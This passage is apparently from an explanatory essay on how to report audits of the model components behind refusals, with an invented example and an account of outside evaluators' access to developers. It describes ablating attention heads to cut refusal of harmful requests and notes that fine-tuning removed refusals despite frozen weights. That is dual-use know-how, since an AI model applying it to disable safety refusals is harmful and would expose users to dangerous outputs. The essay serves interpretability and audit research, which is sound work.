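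Auditors often can't publish the prompts, because the text is dangerous or comes from private records. They can still publish each leading component's score on each prompt, labelled with the prompt's source, language, harm category and template. A reader could then repeat the bootstrap, leave out one category, or check whether a component was flagged because of a few unusual prompts. The record that CircuitKIT saves holds the settings and one score per component, so a reader could use it to try a different cut-off but not to resample the prompts.

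The report should also list undecided components separately. Anani and colleagues leave them out of their certified circuits, so a reader who sees only the final circuit can't tell which of the missing components the evidence rules out and which are undecided. Anani and colleagues also warn that people could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model.

### One finding, written twice

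Here is a poor way to report the invented audit of 1,000 attention heads. All the numbers in both versions are invented.

> Refusal is located in ten attention heads. The finding is stable, with an overlap of 0.81 across 1,000 resamples.

A better version would be:

> Switching off ten attention heads makes the model refuse far fewer plain harmful requests in English. We fixed our sampling plan on 3 March and scored the heads a week later, on 400 requests drawn at random from four public datasets. The developer did not choose the requests but may have trained on them. Six of the ten heads were flagged in at least 99% of 1,000 resamples. The tenth was flagged in 57%, and we can't distinguish it from several heads we left out. Lists from separate draws of 100 requests overlapped by 0.62 within a dataset and 0.44 between datasets. Two of the ten were also flagged when we used harmless requests.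 On 2,000 new requests from a fifth source, the model refused 94% with all heads on, 41% with the ten off, and 52% with only the six most stable off. When we instead switched off ten random heads from the same layers, it refused at least 88% in each of 100 trials. Switching off the original ten lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks from 71% to 69%. We did not test other languages, long conversations or disguised requests, and other heads may also produce refusals.

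"Located" is the most misleading word in the first version. It implies that nothing outside the ten heads can produce a refusal, which no amount of resampling can test.

### How much evidence each use needs

A researcher deciding what to study next can use a list of components based on 128 prompts from one source, provided the report states how the prompts were chosen and scored. If half the heads on the list turn out not to matter, the researcher has only lost some time. Requiring agreement across sources at this stage could do harm, because it would remove components that matter in only one language.

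Changing the model requires stronger evidence, and which mistake is worse depends on the change. The worse mistake in freezing components is to leave out one that matters, since later training could then alter it, but in deleting them it is to include one that the model needs for something else. In the invented audit, the rank intervals showed that 34 heads could be in the true top ten and that four of those were certain to be. A cautious developer would freeze all 34 but delete at most the four.

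The developer can then test the changed model directly, which matters more than how much the lists overlap. Tests of deletion should include ordinary tasks and harmless requests. Tests of freezing should include the kind of fine-tuning the freeze is meant to withstand, because Wei and colleagues froze nearly half of a model's weights and fine-tuning still removed its refusals.

It is harder to support a claim that a model lacks a certain kind of component, because the calibration set may not include the prompts that would activate it. If no component reacts to a user's nationality in any of 300 requests drawn at random from one source, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that such a reaction occurs in fewer than about 1% of requests from that source, but this estimate does not apply to requests from other sources.

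A list of components cannot show that a model is safe. At best it identifies parts the model uses to refuse the tested requests, and the model may comply with others. A safety claim must rest mainly on the model's behaviour, including when people try to make it fail. If the claim also relies on flagged components, for instance because a monitor tracks them, the report should meet every requirement in the table, and someone other than the developer should sample the prompts.

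### The cost of repeating the analysis

For many methods, 100 reruns take less than 100 times the compute of one. Anani and colleagues reused saved forward and backward passes, so 1,000 runs took only about 2.4 times the compute of one. When an importance score is an average over prompts, a rerun only has to average the saved scores again.

Storage can be a bigger problem than computing time. Scores for 1,000 heads on 400 requests are 400,000 numbers, but scores for 6.5 billion weights on 128 prompts are about 830 billion, or 1.7 terabytes at two bytes each. An auditor who ranks weights within each matrix row, as Wei and colleagues did, can bootstrap a random 1% of the rows instead, which takes about 17 gigabytes and gives a good estimate of the overlap for the whole list. With Wanda, the auditor needs to save only the sum of squares for each input on each prompt.

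Auditors can't reuse results this way with some methods. ACDC removes edges one at a time, and each decision depends on the earlier ones. SparseGPT changes the surviving weights as it prunes. Each resample then needs a full run, so an auditor with a limited budget may have to settle for 20 resamples and state that number in the report.

Results saved from earlier passes don't help with new sources of prompts either, because the model has to process every new prompt. With gradient-based scores, 2,000 prompts take roughly as much computation as training on 2,000 examples, which most audits can afford. Collecting and labelling suitable requests in several languages will often cost more than the computation.

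### Current guidance and practice

Guidance on uncertainty in AI testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concerns benchmark scores, not rankings of components. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices, and says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

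A second publication, AI 800-3, is more relevant to calibration data. NIST's *New Report* presents it as a way to make benchmark results more statistically valid. AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Executive Gov, a trade publication, reports that the two can differ and need separate calculations. Auditors similarly have to choose whether their results describe only the 400 requests they used or all requests of that kind. The statistical models NIST recommends can also separate sources of variation, so an auditor could adapt them to estimate how much of a component's score depends on the dataset.

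Whether outside auditors can draw their own prompts depends on their agreements with developers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to a Ukrainian news report, the team's internal tools are roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). That would probably let METR choose prompts for a component audit, although the access is for assessing risk more broadly.

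Publishing the list could be harder. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories, including information about model architecture. A table of flagged heads and their layers might fall into that category.

If a developer wants to keep calibration prompts secret, an auditor could say so at the start of the report and include a table of the important evidence that the report can and cannot discuss. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

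OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as outside assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

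The four differ in how freely they can choose what to test. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff can use some of their own tools and evaluations. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, and Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

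Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's terms for the others. METR will study a single large training run, setting its own priorities and designing its own experiments. It can sample the run's transcripts and monitoring records, which comes closest, of the terms OpenAI has described, to letting an auditor draw prompts from the developer's own pool. Apollo Research gets tools and computing power for independent tests. Goodfire's work is the most similar to an audit of components because it will analyse the inside of models, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

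Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could affect what an audit says about its prompts, because auditors often learn from such conversations how a developer collected its records of harmful requests and which ones it left out. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes this right to discuss the conditions of Apollo's work as an essential part of the agreement.
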